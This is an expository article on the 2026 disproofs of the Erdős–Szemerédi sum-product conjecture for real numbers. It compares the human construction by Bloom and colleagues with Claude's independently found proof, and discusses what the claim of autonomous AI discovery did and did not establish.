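The limits in the lemma are the best possible, because the golden ratio is a unit in the field of √5 that reaches both of them. Its values in the two embeddings are 1.618 and −0.618, and their absolute values are the endpoints of the interval.

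GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, suggested this lemma. The mathematicians had been using a more complicated 1973 result by Andrzej Schinzel on the sizes of algebraic numbers. Schinzel's theorem would have been enough for the disproof, so the model's suggestion shortened the argument but wasn't necessary for it.

### Counting the sums and products

The lower bounds for G and P both come from an averaging argument. As a box of half the required size slides over a lattice, the average number of lattice points in it is its volume divided by the volume of a lattice cell, so in some position it contains at least that many. Subtracting one of these points from all of them gives equally many lattice points in the full-sized box around the origin. For P, one then adds X to every point. For G, the same argument applies to the lattice of logarithms, and the inequality R ≤ Δ bounds the volume of its cells.

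The upper bound for GG uses Lemma 3.4 again. Two units that differ by more than a sign must differ by a factor of at least φ in some embedding, so their logarithms are at least 0.48 apart in some coordinate. This limits how many units fit in the box of size 2Y that contains GG.

Every element of A is at most 1.2Xe^Y in absolute value in every embedding, so every sum of two elements is at most 2.4Xe^Y. The sums are therefore algebraic integers lying in one box, and the packing argument with unit cubes limits how many there can be.

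Leaving out factors such as √d, which grow more slowly than any exponential in d, the counts are:

| Set | Number of elements |
| --- | --- |
| G | at least (Y/D)^d |
| P | at least (0.2X/√D)^d |
| A | at least (0.2XY/D^1.5)^d |
| GG | at most (11Y)^d |
| A+A | at most (5Xe^Y)^d |

Every product of two elements of A is an element of GG times an element of PP, and PP has at most |P|^2 elements. Therefore |AA| is at most |GG| · |P|^2. Dividing by |A|^2 = |G|^2 · |P|^2 leaves |GG|/|G|^2, which is at most (11D^2/Y)^d. For the sums, the table gives

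|A+A|/|A|^2 ≤ (125 · D^3 · e^Y/(X · Y^2))^d.

One can now choose the constants in order. The tower of fields determines D. Choosing Y slightly above 22D^2 makes the product bound smaller than 2^(−d). This makes e^Y enormous, but X is still free, and choosing X slightly above 250 · D^3 · e^Y/Y^2 makes the sum bound smaller than 2^(−d) as well. Finally, d goes to infinity with X and Y fixed.

Since A has at most about (3XY)^d elements, a saving of 2^d is a saving of |A|^c with c = log 2/log(3XY). This c does not depend on d, so the conjecture is false. If Y had to grow with d, c would shrink to zero. Claude's unit-distance paper lost its power saving this way because its box grew with the degree.

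Y is about 16 million with these choices, and X is about e to the power of 16 million. The resulting c is about 0.00000004.

The same construction can make the sum set much smaller. Increasing X enlarges P and the box containing the sums by the same factor, so |A+A| stays below a fixed exponential in d times |A|, while |A| grows as large as one likes. Bloom and colleagues deduce that for every ε between 0 and 1 there are arbitrarily large sets with

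|A+A| ≤ |A|^(1+ε) and |AA| ≤ |A|^(2−cε).

Solymosi's inequality, |A+A|^2 · |AA| ≥ |A|^(4−o(1)), implies that if |A+A| is at most |A|^(1+ε), then |AA| is at least |A|^(2−2ε−o(1)). The saving in the exponent can therefore be at most proportional to ε, though there is a large gap between a tiny c and the upper limit of 2 on the constant.

### The size of the saving

The authors preferred a proof with unspecified constants and only sketched the numerical version. Using Y = 1,140,402 and X ≈ e^1,140,402, they get c ≥ 0.00000087, but warn that this value "should not be taken too seriously".

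A simple calculation explains the number. If the bound on |AA|/|A|^2 is (L/Y)^d for some constant L, each dimension reduces the bound by a factor of Y/L. It also multiplies |A| by roughly e^Y, because X has to be about that large. So c is approximately log(Y/L)/Y, which has a maximum of 1/(eL) at Y = eL. The paper's estimates give L ≈ 419,531, so 1/(eL) ≈ 0.00000088.

Reducing L is therefore the obvious way to improve the result, and it took one day. *A Checked Improvement of the Numerical Constant in Section 5* (Althoefer 2026), which lists GPT-5.5 Thinking as second author, reduces L to 515 and raises c to 0.0007. It keeps the sets G, P and A and changes two estimates.

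Most of the gain comes from comparing GG with G directly. The original proof compares an upper bound for |GG|, which assumes that units are packed as densely as Lemma 3.4 allows, with a lower bound for |G|, which assumes that they are as sparse as the regulator allows. No lattice can be both, so the resulting estimate is weaker than necessary. Althoefer's note instead shows that, for any lattice, doubling the size of the box multiplies the number of lattice points by at most 5^(d−1).

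To see this, choose as many points as possible in the larger box so that no two differ by an element of the smaller box. Half-sized copies of the smaller box around the chosen points don't overlap, and they all fit inside a box five times as wide as each copy. The logarithms lie in d − 1 dimensions, so there are at most 5^(d−1) chosen points. Every other point of the larger box differs from a chosen point by an element of the smaller box, since otherwise it could have been added.

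The second change concerns the regulator. Bloom and colleagues derive their bound from an inequality that holds for every s > 1, and set s = 2. Setting s ≈ 1.37 improves the bound from about 225^d to 103^d.

By October the saving had grown much further. *Ideal-Smooth Sets and an Explicit Upper Bound for the Real Sum-Product Exponent* (Zhang, Zeng and Wang, 2026) constructs arbitrarily large sets A with both counts at most |A|^1.95835, the record as of that month.

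| 2026 | Who | Saving c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 May | Bloom and colleagues | 0.00000087 |
| 28 May | Althoefer, with GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.0007 |
| 3 June | Claude | 0.00001 |
| October | Zhang and colleagues | 0.04165 |

Claude's constant is better than that of the original paper, but was already behind the public record when Alpöge posted.

Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to the construction. One real embedding is enough to map a set in a number field to a set of real numbers, so the field's other embeddings can be complex. Allowing complex embeddings let them use towers of number fields with a root discriminant below 84.4, about a tenth of the earlier value, and the algebraic integers in these fields are correspondingly denser.

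They also enlarged the multiplicative factor G, which contains not only units but also elements built from selected small prime ideals, each raised to a limited power. To keep the factorisation of each element of A unique, they removed from P everything divisible by one of the selected primes. An early version of the May disproof had also used small primes, much as the unit-distance proof did. Bloom and colleagues were surprised to find that units alone were enough and dropped the primes for simplicity, but they expected an optimised version to use them again.

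The true exponent for real numbers therefore lies between Cushman's 1.3356 and 1.95835. Nobody has a well-supported guess about where.

### Longer sums and other number systems

The box of units is already a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about sums and products of r elements, if r is large. Here one takes A = G and leaves out P. A sum of r units from the box is at most re^Y in every embedding, so there are at most (3re^Y)^d such sums. The products of r units lie in the unit box of size rY, which contains at most about (6rY)^d elements. A itself has at least about (Y/D)^d. Choosing Y close to log r then makes both counts at most

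|A|^(C · log r/log log r)

for some constant C, where Erdős had expected nearly |A|^r. By results of Akshat Mudgal and of Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao, the exponent always has to be at least a fixed power of log r. Bloom and colleagues think their own dependence on r is probably the right one.

If the sums of r units all lie in a small set, many of them coincide, so some number x is the sum of r units in a great many ways. Dividing each of these equations by x gives solutions of x₁ + … + x_r = 1 whose terms come from a multiplicative group with at most d generators. For large r, the number of solutions is exponential in d. Jan-Hendrik Evertse, Hans Peter Schlickewei and Wolfgang Schmidt had proved an exponential upper bound for such equations, and number theorists had conjectured that the true maximum was much smaller. These solutions show that the conjecture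 is false for groups of real numbers.

The construction also works modulo a prime p. If p splits completely in the field, reducing modulo a prime factor of p in the field sends every algebraic integer to a remainder modulo p. Two different elements of A can have the same remainder only if p divides the norm of their difference. That norm is at most (4Xe^Y)^d, so the remainders are all different when p is larger than this bound. So for every sufficiently large p there is a set A of remainders with at least p^c and fewer than √p elements, for which both counts are at most |A|^(2−c).

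Lower bounds for remainders have improved since then. Bloom and colleagues cite an exponent of 5/4 for sets of fewer than √p elements. *A Szemerédi-Trotter Theorem in Arbitrary Fields* (2026) raises this to 52/41 ≈ 1.268 for sets of up to p^(41/71) elements, and to 49/38 ≈ 1.289 for sets of up to p^(1/3) elements, with an arbitrarily small loss in each case.

The savings are larger in function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers and algebraic curves with many points over a finite field replace number fields with many embeddings. Over the field with 1,024 elements, Bloom and colleagues keep both counts below |A|^1.906, a larger saving than anyone has achieved for real numbers.

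### The integers and fields of bounded degree

None of this disproves the conjecture for integers, and Bloom and colleagues note that it may also still hold in fields of bounded degree.

Large degree matters partly because an ordinary whole number m has few divisors, at most m^(o(1)). So if all the elements of an integer set A are below some fixed power of |A|, each product comes from only |A|^(o(1)) pairs, and the product set has nearly |A|^2 elements. An integer counterexample would need much larger elements, which makes it harder to keep the number of sums small. In a field of large degree, units remove this constraint, because even 1 can be written as a product of two small units in exponentially many ways.

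*The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, 2026) shows that the construction cannot work in a single fixed field, whatever the sizes of X and Y. Suppose that |AA| is at most |A|^(2−δ) for a fixed δ > 0. By a version of the divisor argument, P contributes almost nothing to this saving, so |G| must be at least a fixed power of |A|. In a field of fixed degree, the number of units in a box grows only like a power of Y, so Y must also be at least a power of |A|.

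The elements of A then range in size over a factor of about e^(2Y). Two elements chosen at random almost always differ greatly in size, and when they do, their sum determines both, as with powers of 2. Lemley and Chew make this precise with deep theorems about logarithms of algebraic numbers, and find that a fixed power saving in the products forces |A+A| to be close to |A|^2/2, the largest value possible.

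Their theorem covers a broader family of sets than the May construction, but it requires all the sets to come from one field. It does not exclude a counterexample that uses a different field for each set, such as one where every field has degree below 10.

A second October paper, *Near-quadratic sum-product estimates in fixed number fields* (Zhang, Zeng and Wang, 2026), drops the assumption that A has the form GP. It considers any set of N nonzero elements in a fixed field, each involving at most k prime ideals, and shows that if k grows more slowly than log N/log log N, the larger of the two counts is at least N^(2−o(1)). The best previous exponent under this kind of hypothesis was 12/7. For integers, a counterexample must therefore contain numbers with many different prime factors. Erdős and Szemerédi had built a set from products of many small primes in 1983, but it fell short of a power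 saving.

The full integer conjecture was still open at the end of October 2026. *The Entropic Sum-Product Phenomenon* (2026) described it as open in July, and both October papers on fixed fields treat it as an unproved prediction. When the disproof appeared, the best recorded lower bound for the integers was 1.3356, the same as for the real numbers, because no one had found a general way to use the fact that the elements are integers.

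A related problem gives evidence that integers and real numbers can behave differently. In *More sum-product type counterexamples*, Roche-Newton, Schildkraut and Warren (2026) adapted the construction to the expression xy + z, with x, y and z in A. They showed that the expression takes at most |A|^(2−c) different values for suitable large sets A of real numbers, and that the corresponding exponent for integers is strictly larger. So a counterexample built from fields of growing degree need not have an integer version, and the May disproof is only weak evidence against the integer conjecture.

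### How much AI contributed, and how people reacted

In the paper's short statement on the role of AI, the authors say they used GPT-5.5 Pro "as a sounding board" early on. They describe the final proof and its main ideas as almost entirely human-generated, except for Lemma 3.4, and say they wrote the entire paper themselves.

As with Alpöge's statement about Claude, a reader cannot verify this from the proof. But the authors name the lemma that the model suggested, and the paper shows exactly what it does. AI also contributed indirectly, since a model had found the unit-distance counterexample that made the authors return to the problem.

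By late May 2026, a human solution to a famous Erdős problem was unusual enough to be the headline. Someone posted the paper by Bloom and colleagues on Hacker News under the title "Humans have disproved the sum-product conjectures for real numbers". The Computational Complexity blog post *Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!* (2026) parodied the usual announcements of AI results. In it, an invented Abel Prize winner did not expect humans to get this far so soon, and mathematics departments are planning workshops on "Human Alignment".

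Some of the post's points are serious. It accepts that the proof was mostly human, because people who had used AI would have bragged about it. It notes that the necessary ideas already existed but the right combination was hard to find, because algebraic number theory is not a standard tool in this area and most people believed the conjecture. It also points out that refuting the real version took only one construction, while proving the conjecture for whole numbers would require an argument covering every finite set of them. The post appeared four days after Alpöge's announcement and does not mention Claude.

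Mathematicians were still studying the proof in the autumn. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest scheduled a lecture for 19 October to go through the counterexample in detail, including the number theory it relies on.

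## How Claude was tested and what "autonomously" covered

Bloom and colleagues published their disproof on Wednesday 27 May. Alpöge gave Claude the same problem that weekend, 30 and 31 May, and announced the result in a thread on 3 June. Almost everything outsiders know about the run comes from that thread and from Alpöge's replies to questions about the method.

### The weekend run

Sawin, who co-wrote the human disproof with three others, approved of the test. His approval was a courtesy between mathematicians and is not evidence that he observed the run.

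Alpöge put the problem into the harness that had already handled the unit-distance conjecture. Anthropic's team had built it after AI solved another Erdős problem, number 1196, according to The Decoder, so they didn't design it for the sum-product problem. For that problem, Alpöge describes a loop in which Claude refereed its own drafts until one passed. Claude then rewrote the result in a style Alpöge had requested.

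Alpöge reports that Claude had no internet access and that the people running the test took care that no part of the human construction reached it.

Because of the rewriting, the eight published pages differ from the draft that passed. *A Counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^(2−ε) Sum–Product Bound over ℝ* contains only mathematics and does not describe the run that produced it.

Having a model referee its own drafts can work because a fresh instance only has to look for a step that fails, not find the proof again. But instances of the same model may miss the same errors. The unit-distance paper was produced with the same harness and still has a faulty proposition near the end, although Opus 4.7 may have introduced that error when it prepared the text.

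Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, attributes the June proof to an agent based on Claude Mythos, citing Alpöge's post. That fits the unit-distance test, which also used Mythos. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, which it describes as a "Mythos-class" model, but as Huang points out, the exact model and agent behind the proof are still not public.

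### What "autonomously" can mean

The word can refer to at least five different things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

#### No mathematics from people during the run

Most readers would take "autonomously" to mean that nobody needed to suggest a lemma or point out a gap. Alpöge's description supports this, since the harness supplied the problem, passed ideas between instances and returned drafts for revision.

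The exact messages still matter, as two later Anthropic projects show. Anthropic reports that the human input in the work on the Riemann zeta function was mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". These messages contained no mathematics, but they seem to have helped Claude get over its doubt that it could make progress.

The other project, which Anthropic published in July, was a search for weaknesses in encryption methods. Willison (2026), in *28th July 2026*, describes the main human interventions as encouragement to keep going and find something worth publishing. But in one of the messages Willison quotes, someone who knew which targets would be interesting suggested attacking a version of the AES cipher cut down to seven rounds ("why not do aes-128 r7?").

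A conversation can therefore include some steering and still be fairly summarized as "mostly encouragement." For the sum-product run, only the summary is available, not the conversation itself.

#### No looking up the answer

Claude could have obtained the human proof from the internet during the run or from its training data. Alpöge ruled out the first by blocking internet access. The training data is unlikely to have included the proof, because the human paper was only three days old when the weekend began and Mythos had already been in use for the unit-distance test.

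The published proof also looks like independent work. It uses a tower of fields with root discriminant about 21,123, while Bloom and colleagues used one with 857.57, and it rules out collisions with a different argument from their golden-ratio lemma. Someone copying the human paper would have had no reason to choose the worse tower. Claude's list of known lower bounds ends with Rudnev and Stevens and omits the two 2025 improvements, as one might expect from a model working from memory. This is weaker evidence than the original draft would be, because Claude rewrote the text on request.

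Alpöge's assurance concerns the human sum-product construction, but the unit-distance proofs would also have been a large hint, because they contain the idea of letting the degree grow. Huang does not count an earlier disproof by GPT-5.5 Pro as autonomous, because a person had given the model the unit-distance proof and told it to use the same approach.

Claude's two papers both start their towers from the field of √111,546,435. This number is the product of the odd primes from 3 to 23, and when odd primes are multiplied in order, it is the first product for which the standard criterion of Golod and Shafarevich guarantees an infinite tower. A model that needed such a field twice could easily arrive at the same one both times. The shared field could also mean that material from the unit-distance run found its way into the later one, but separate choices are the simpler explanation.

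#### No hint that the conjecture is false

A prompt that asks for a disproof reveals that the conjecture is false, which experts had wrong for fifty years. Alpöge has not published the prompt for the run that produced the proof. The nearest evidence is *An unconditional chain, not asserted*, a document on Anthropic's file server about a run in which the solver found a disproof but declined to assert it. According to its abstract, the solver's task was to "resolve" the conjecture with "no hints and no access to prior work on the problem", and this was "audited in full".

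The solver's behavior makes this believable. It doubted its own construction because experts believed the conjecture, and it would have had little reason to if it had been told in the prompt that the conjecture was false or had seen the human paper. However, the document doesn't name the model or give the date, and it describes a different run from the one that led to the published proof. Both runs may have used the same neutral wording, but a reader would need the prompt to confirm it.

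Huang's own prompt gave away the answer by presenting the disproof as an established theorem. Huang argues that one could remove this hint by asking for a proof and a disproof in separate runs, at about twice the cost. That estimate is reasonable for a model that treats its own findings as correct. For the solver that would not assert its result, knowing the answer might have determined whether it finished a correct argument or set it aside.

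#### No human choice of problem

Claude was not autonomous in the choice of problem. Alpöge chose it knowing that the conjecture was false, that a short disproof existed, and that the disproof relied on number fields of growing degree. Claude had used such fields in the same harness about a week earlier.

The choice of problem itself carries this information, because the person choosing can pick one that suits the model's strengths and leave out the hundreds it couldn't solve. This can affect the result even if none of the information appears in the prompt and the model doesn't remember its earlier work.

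*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives an idea of the odds of solving a hard Erdős problem chosen without knowing whether it is within reach. Bloom selected 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from the 652 that were open on his Erdős problems website in August 2026. Five AI models attempted all 68, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. The comparison is rough because the benchmark requires proofs in Lean and Anthropic may have spent far more than $300. Still, someone who picks a problem this way should expect most runs to fail.

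The choice was also a large part of the human authors' contribution. When they returned to the sum-product problem after the unit-distance result, they had reason to hope that growing degree would help, but they didn't know that it would. They still had to decide that a refutation was worth attempting, a decision Claude didn't have to make.

The test is still fair, because failure on a problem known to be solvable is informative, whereas failure on an open problem might only mean that the problem is too hard for everyone. But a success here is evidence that Claude could find this disproof when someone directed it to the problem. It is little evidence of how often Claude would succeed on famous conjectures whose status nobody knows.

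#### No human selection among outputs

The run in which Claude withheld its disproof shows that it produced more than one answer to the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI 170 Lack of Executive Order*, notes the same about the unit-distance test. Someone at Anthropic then decided which papers to put online.

Reporting only successful runs can make an unreliable method look reliable. If a run succeeds one time in twenty, thirty runs have about a 79% chance of producing at least one success. A reader who sees only the successful paper cannot tell whether the system succeeds every time or only rarely.

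Whether the process was autonomous depends partly on who selected the correct draft. If a number theorist reads thirty drafts and finds the correct one, part of the achievement belongs to the number theorist. The process is still autonomous if Claude rejects the other twenty-nine itself, and the failures only use more compute. In Alpöge's account, Claude did the selecting, at least within a single run, by refereeing drafts until one passed.

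### What Alpöge did not publish

Checking Alpöge's account of how Claude found the proof would require information that is missing:

| Not published | What it would help to settle |
| --- | --- |
| The harness | Whether its standing instructions favor certain methods, such as number fields |
| The prompts | Whether their wording suggested a disproof or a direction |
| The number of runs | How many attempts the published proof stands for |
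| The success rate | Whether Claude finds such a proof reliably or occasionally |
| The cost | Whether others could afford to do the same |

Companies can release more than this without giving away a model. For the encryption project, Anthropic disclosed a running time of 60 hours, an estimated cost of about $100,000 and some of the prompts. OpenAI said each of its ten mathematical results in August cost less than $2,000. But Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

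People who replied to Alpöge's thread in June raised much the same objection. Some asked for the harness, so that others could see what it contributed, and some asked how many attempts had been made to get the one success.

Adamczewski and Bloom summarise a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which Terence Tao later raised general concerns about such claims. Tao observed that "successes are announced and failures are not", that companies often leave out the cost, and that the users are likely to be mathematically sophisticated and their prompts may steer the search. All three points apply to the June test. His further concern, that a solution may already exist in the literature, applies less, for the reasons given above.

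Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Hulick (2026) reported a related worry about OpenAI's unit-distance result in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*. The result was correct, but it challenged mathematicians' norms about checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone. Claude's sum-product paper has a checkable proof, but it does less well on openness because nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the search.

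Alpöge answered the question about the denominator by saying that the process had not involved sifting through many wrong proofs. If so, the published paper was not a rare success that an expert picked out from many failures. The reply is plausible, partly because Huang later got correct disproofs in seven of eight trials from a public OpenAI model with a much simpler setup, though the prompt stated the answer. But Alpöge gave no number. "Not many" could describe a method that works nearly every time or one that works every fifth time, and it is unclear whether runs that ended without any proof count.

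Publishing the harness now would only partly make up for this. Outsiders could run it on Fable 5, but Anthropic released that model after the human disproof appeared, so they would have to rule out that its training data included the disproof. Huang avoided this problem by using a model released before 27 May. The cleanest repetition with Claude would use the Mythos version that Alpöge ran, which only Anthropic can arrange.

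## Claude's proof, step by step

Anyone can check the proof without access to the harness. *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^{2−ε} sum–product bound over R* has one theorem: there are arbitrarily large finite sets A of real numbers for which |A+A| and |AA| are both smaller than |A|^(2−0.00001). Like Bloom and colleagues, Claude multiplies a box G of units by a set P of algebraic integers in a totally real field of large degree d, then uses one embedding to turn the products into real numbers. The two proofs differ in their fields, most of their estimates and how they rule out collisions.

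Claude writes Θ for the limit that Bloom and colleagues call Y. So G consists of the units whose absolute value lies between e^(−Θ) and e^Θ in every embedding. All logarithms below are natural.

### A tower over one quadratic field

Bloom and colleagues take their fields from Martinet's theorem. Claude builds a tower explicitly, starting from the field of √D, where

D = 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 · 17 · 19 · 23 = 111,546,435.

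D leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so the field has discriminant 4D, and the nine primes that ramify in it are 2 and the eight prime factors of D. Each of the nine generates the square of a prime ideal, so the class of that prime ideal has trivial square. Gauss's genus theory, which counts such classes, shows that the class group contains at least 9 − 2 = 7 independent classes of order 2, meaning that its 2-rank is at least 7.

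Each step of the tower is the largest unramified abelian extension whose degree is a power of 2. By the Golod–Shafarevich criterion, the tower over a real quadratic field is infinite if the 2-rank is at least 2 + 2√3, or about 5.46.

This threshold comes from counting generators and relations. The symmetries of the whole tower over its first field form a group, and the number of generators this group needs equals the 2-rank. Shafarevich proved that, over a real quadratic field, the group needs at most 2 more relations than generators. A finite group of this kind with g generators must have more than g²/4 relations, so one with 7 generators would need at least 13. This group has 7 generators and at most 9 relations, so it is infinite.

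*The Golod–Shafarevich inequality*, a problem page in a public benchmark for the Lean proof checker, sketches why so few relations cannot make a group finite. One counts, level by level, the independent elements of an algebra built from the group. With 7 generators and 9 relations, these counts are at least the coefficients of 1/(1 − 7t + 9t²). Those coefficients (1, 7, 40, 217, 1,159 and so on) keep growing, but the counts for a finite group would eventually be zero.

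The criterion explains why Claude's product runs up to 23. The product of the odd primes up to 19 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so 2 does not ramify. That leaves seven ramified primes and a guaranteed 2-rank of only 5. Including 23 makes both 23 and 2 ramify, which raises the guaranteed rank to 7.

Because no further ramification occurs, every field in the tower has the same root discriminant as the first, 2√D ≈ 21,123. This is about 25 times the value in the fields that Bloom and colleagues use for their numerical estimate. Claude could have obtained a smaller value with the same criterion. The product of the primes from 2 to 19 is 9,699,690, and the field of its square root has eight ramified primes, a 2-rank of at least 6 and a root discriminant of about 6,229. But the theorem only requires the root discriminant to be bounded across the tower.

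### The regulator bound

The root discriminant determines how densely the algebraic integers lie. For the units, Claude also needs an upper bound on the regulator R, and gets it from the analytic class number formula. For a totally real field of degree d the formula is

κ = 2^(d−1) · h · R/√Δ,

where h is the class number and Δ the discriminant. The number κ is the residue at 1 of the field's zeta function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function. It measures how common ideals are, since about κT ideals have norm at most T. In the field of √2, where h = 1, R ≈ 0.88 and Δ = 8, the formula gives κ ≈ 0.62. This predicts about six ideals of norm at most 10, and there are seven.

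The class number is at least 1, so an upper bound on κ gives an upper bound on R. Stéphane Louboutin proved one that holds for every number field other than the rational numbers:

κ ≤ (e · log Δ/(2(d − 1)))^(d−1).

In Claude's tower log Δ is less than 9.96d, so the expression in the outer brackets stays bounded as d grows, and κ is at most about 13.5^d. Solving the class number formula for R means multiplying this bound on κ by √Δ, which is about 145^d, and dividing by roughly 2^d. R is therefore at most about 984^d, which Claude rounds up to e^(6.90d).

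This estimate is sharper than the one in the human proof. In Claude's tower, the inequality that Bloom and colleagues derive for R would give a weaker bound of about 5,530^d. In their own fields, Louboutin's bound gives about 134^d, compared with 225^d from their inequality.

### Counting units, and the factor 5^d

The logarithms of the units form a lattice, and Claude needs to count its points in the cube where every coordinate is between −Θ and Θ. Claude uses van der Corput's theorem, as in the unit-distance paper. The theorem requires a lattice that spans all d dimensions, but the unit lattice spans only d − 1 because the coordinates of each point add up to zero.

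Claude's solution is to add one more generator, the vector whose coordinates are all 2Θ + 1. A point of the enlarged lattice that uses this vector has coordinates adding up to at least d(2Θ + 1) in absolute value. The coordinates of a point in the cube add up to at most dΘ. So the new generator contributes no points to the cube, and van der Corput's theorem counts only units. It gives

|G| ≥ Θ^(d−1)/(3dR).

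Ignoring factors that grow more slowly than an exponential in d, G therefore has at least (Θ/e^6.90)^d elements.

The product of two units from G lies in the box with 2Θ in place of Θ. Claude bounds the size of this larger box with the same covering argument as Althoefer's note, and finds that it holds at most 5^d times as many units as G. As in the human proof, |AA| is at most |GG| · |P|², so

|AA| ≤ 5^d · |G| · |P|².

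If A has its full size |G| · |P|, this is smaller than |A|² by a factor of |G|/5^d. Claude can make that factor exponentially large by choosing log Θ greater than 6.90 + log 5 ≈ 8.51. The paper uses log Θ = 9, so Θ = e^9 ≈ 8,103.

### Remainder 1 modulo m

A has its full size only if there are no collisions. Bloom and colleagues took the elements of P from a narrow range, but Claude instead puts a condition on remainders.

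The paper sets m to e^(2Θ) rounded up to a whole number, plus 2. P consists of the numbers 1 + my, where y is any algebraic integer whose absolute value is at most a fixed limit S in every embedding. So every element of P leaves remainder 1 modulo m, meaning that subtracting 1 gives m times an algebraic integer.

Suppose two pairs collide, so that ux = u′x′ with u and u′ in G and x and x′ in P. Let w = u/u′ = x′/x.

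- As a quotient of two units, w is a unit. In every embedding u is at most e^Θ and u′ at least e^(−Θ) in absolute value, so w is at most e^(2Θ).
- Both x and x′ = wx leave remainder 1 modulo m, so w does too. Therefore w − 1 = mβ for some algebraic integer β.

If w is not 1, then β is not zero, so its norm is at least 1 in absolute value. Since w − 1 = mβ and there are d embeddings, the norm of w − 1 is at least m^d in absolute value. But in each embedding, w − 1 has absolute value at most e^(2Θ) + 1, which is less than m. The norm is the product of the d embedded values, so its absolute value is less than m^d. This contradiction shows that w = 1, so the two pairs are the same.

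The field of √2 gives a small example. With Θ = 1, the box G contains six units: ±1, ±(1 + √2) and ±(√2 − 1). Here e² ≈ 7.39, so m = 10. Ratios of units in G are at most 5.83 in absolute value. Other than 1, the smallest powers of 1 + √2, up to sign, that leave remainder 1 modulo 10 are −99 − 70√2 and its inverse. The first is about −198, far too large in absolute value to be such a ratio.

### Why the condition costs little

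With Θ = e^9, the number m has 7,039 digits, and only one in m^d algebraic integers leaves remainder 1 modulo m. The construction needs a dense set to keep the number of sums low, so discarding almost all the integers in a box might seem to ruin it.

The product set is unaffected. The size of P cancels when one compares |AA| with |A|², so P can be as sparse as necessary.

The sparseness does matter for the sum set, but a larger S makes up for it. The elements of P are at most about mS in absolute value, and multiplying by a unit from G can increase this by a factor of e^Θ. All the sums therefore lie in a box of size about 2e^Θ · mS, which contains at most about (4e^(3Θ) · S)^d algebraic integers. P has at least about (S/145)^d elements, and |P|² is a factor of |A|². The upper bound for the number of sums therefore grows like S^d, while the lower bound for |A|² grows like S^(2d). Once S is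 a large enough multiple of e^(3Θ), the sum set is much smaller than |A|².

None of these choices depends on d, because Θ determines m, and Θ and m determine how large S must be. The power saving therefore remains as the degree tends to infinity.

The remainder condition reduces the saving c in the exponent to about a third of what it would otherwise be. Without the condition, S would only have to be about e^Θ, as in the human construction. With it, S has to be about e^(3Θ), which makes log |A| about three times as large. The factor saved in the products is unchanged, so it is a smaller power of |A|.

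### The final inequality

The paper sets S = e^(3Θ+30). The theorem requires |AA| to be below |A|^(2−ε) with ε = 0.00001. Using the bound on |AA| and |A| = |G| · |P|, it is enough that

5^d · |P|^ε < |G|^(1−ε).

Taking logarithms and dividing by d gives a budget per unit of degree. P has at most (2S + 1)^d elements, and log(2S + 1) is less than 24,341, so |P|^ε uses 0.24 of the budget. The paper proves slightly more than it needs, with an extra factor of e^(−d/20), which uses another 0.05.

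| Product set | Per unit of degree |
| --- | --- |
| log Θ | 9.00 |
| Regulator | −6.90 |
| Doubling the unit box | −1.61 |
| Saving \|A\|^ε | −0.24 |
| Extra factor e^(−d/20) | −0.05 |
| Remainder | 0.20 |

The remainder has to cover the terms that do not grow in proportion to d. These come from the factor Θ^(d−1)/(3d) in the unit count and total 9 + log(3d). At degree 100 this is 14.7, or about 0.15 per unit of degree, so the inequality holds. Claude rounds less favorably and has 0.18 left instead of 0.20, which is still enough. These terms matter less as the degree grows.

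For the sum set, the numbers are much larger but the comparison is easier:

| Sum set | Per unit of degree |
| --- | --- |
| log of the bound for \|A+A\|, with the extra factor | at most 48,650.3 |
| log of \|A\|^(2−ε), before small terms | at least 48,672.3 |

The difference of 22 comes mainly from the 30 in S = e^(3Θ+30). This difference easily covers the small terms, which are about 0.3 per unit of degree at degree 100. The product set therefore limits ε. Even there Claude leaves some room, since with the same Θ and S the estimates would support ε = 0.00002 in large degrees.

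### How large the smallest example is

The paper estimates that the first set has about e^(2.4 · 10^6) elements, a number with about a million digits. This estimate is for degree 100, the lowest degree for which the inequalities are proved. But the degree of every field in the tower is a power of 2, so none has degree 100.

The tower's first step is also large. Because the 2-rank is at least 7, this step multiplies the degree by at least 2^7, from 2 to at least 256. The number of elements in a set from that field has about 2.7 million digits or more.

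Smaller fields lie between the steps of the tower. An infinite group of this kind has subgroups of every power-of-2 index, a fact that Bloom and colleagues use for a similar purpose, and each subgroup corresponds to a field. These fields are all totally real and have the same root discriminant, so Claude's proof applies to them unchanged. The smallest degree it covers is then 128, for which |A| has about 1.35 million digits.

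The number |A|² then has about 2.7 million digits. The estimates show that the product set is smaller than |A|² by a factor of at least 10^20, and the sum set by a factor of more than 10^1,200. The violation of the conjecture is slight, since the product set's size may have only about 20 fewer digits than |A|².

### Comparison with the human proof

Huang compares ten disproofs, including Claude's and the human one. All ten use totally real fields of growing degree and bounded root discriminant. Huang finds that Claude's proof has the same basic construction as the human proof but handles collisions differently from all the other nine.

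| | Bloom and colleagues | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root discriminant | 857.57 | 21,123 |
| Regulator, in their own fields | at most about 225^d | at most about 984^d |
| Elements of P | close to X in every embedding | remainder 1 modulo m |
| What rules out collisions | no unit except ±1 is close to ±1 everywhere | a norm would be both at least m^d and less than m^d |
| Bound on \|GG\| | units cannot lie too close together | covering argument, factor 5^d |
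| Size of log \|A\| per unit of degree | about Y | about 3Θ |
| Saving c | 0.00000087 | 0.00001 |

The two proofs overlap considerably. Both use the packing argument for boxes of algebraic integers, bound |PP| by |P|², and fix the sizes of the boxes before letting d grow. A reader who understands one needs only a few pages to follow the other.

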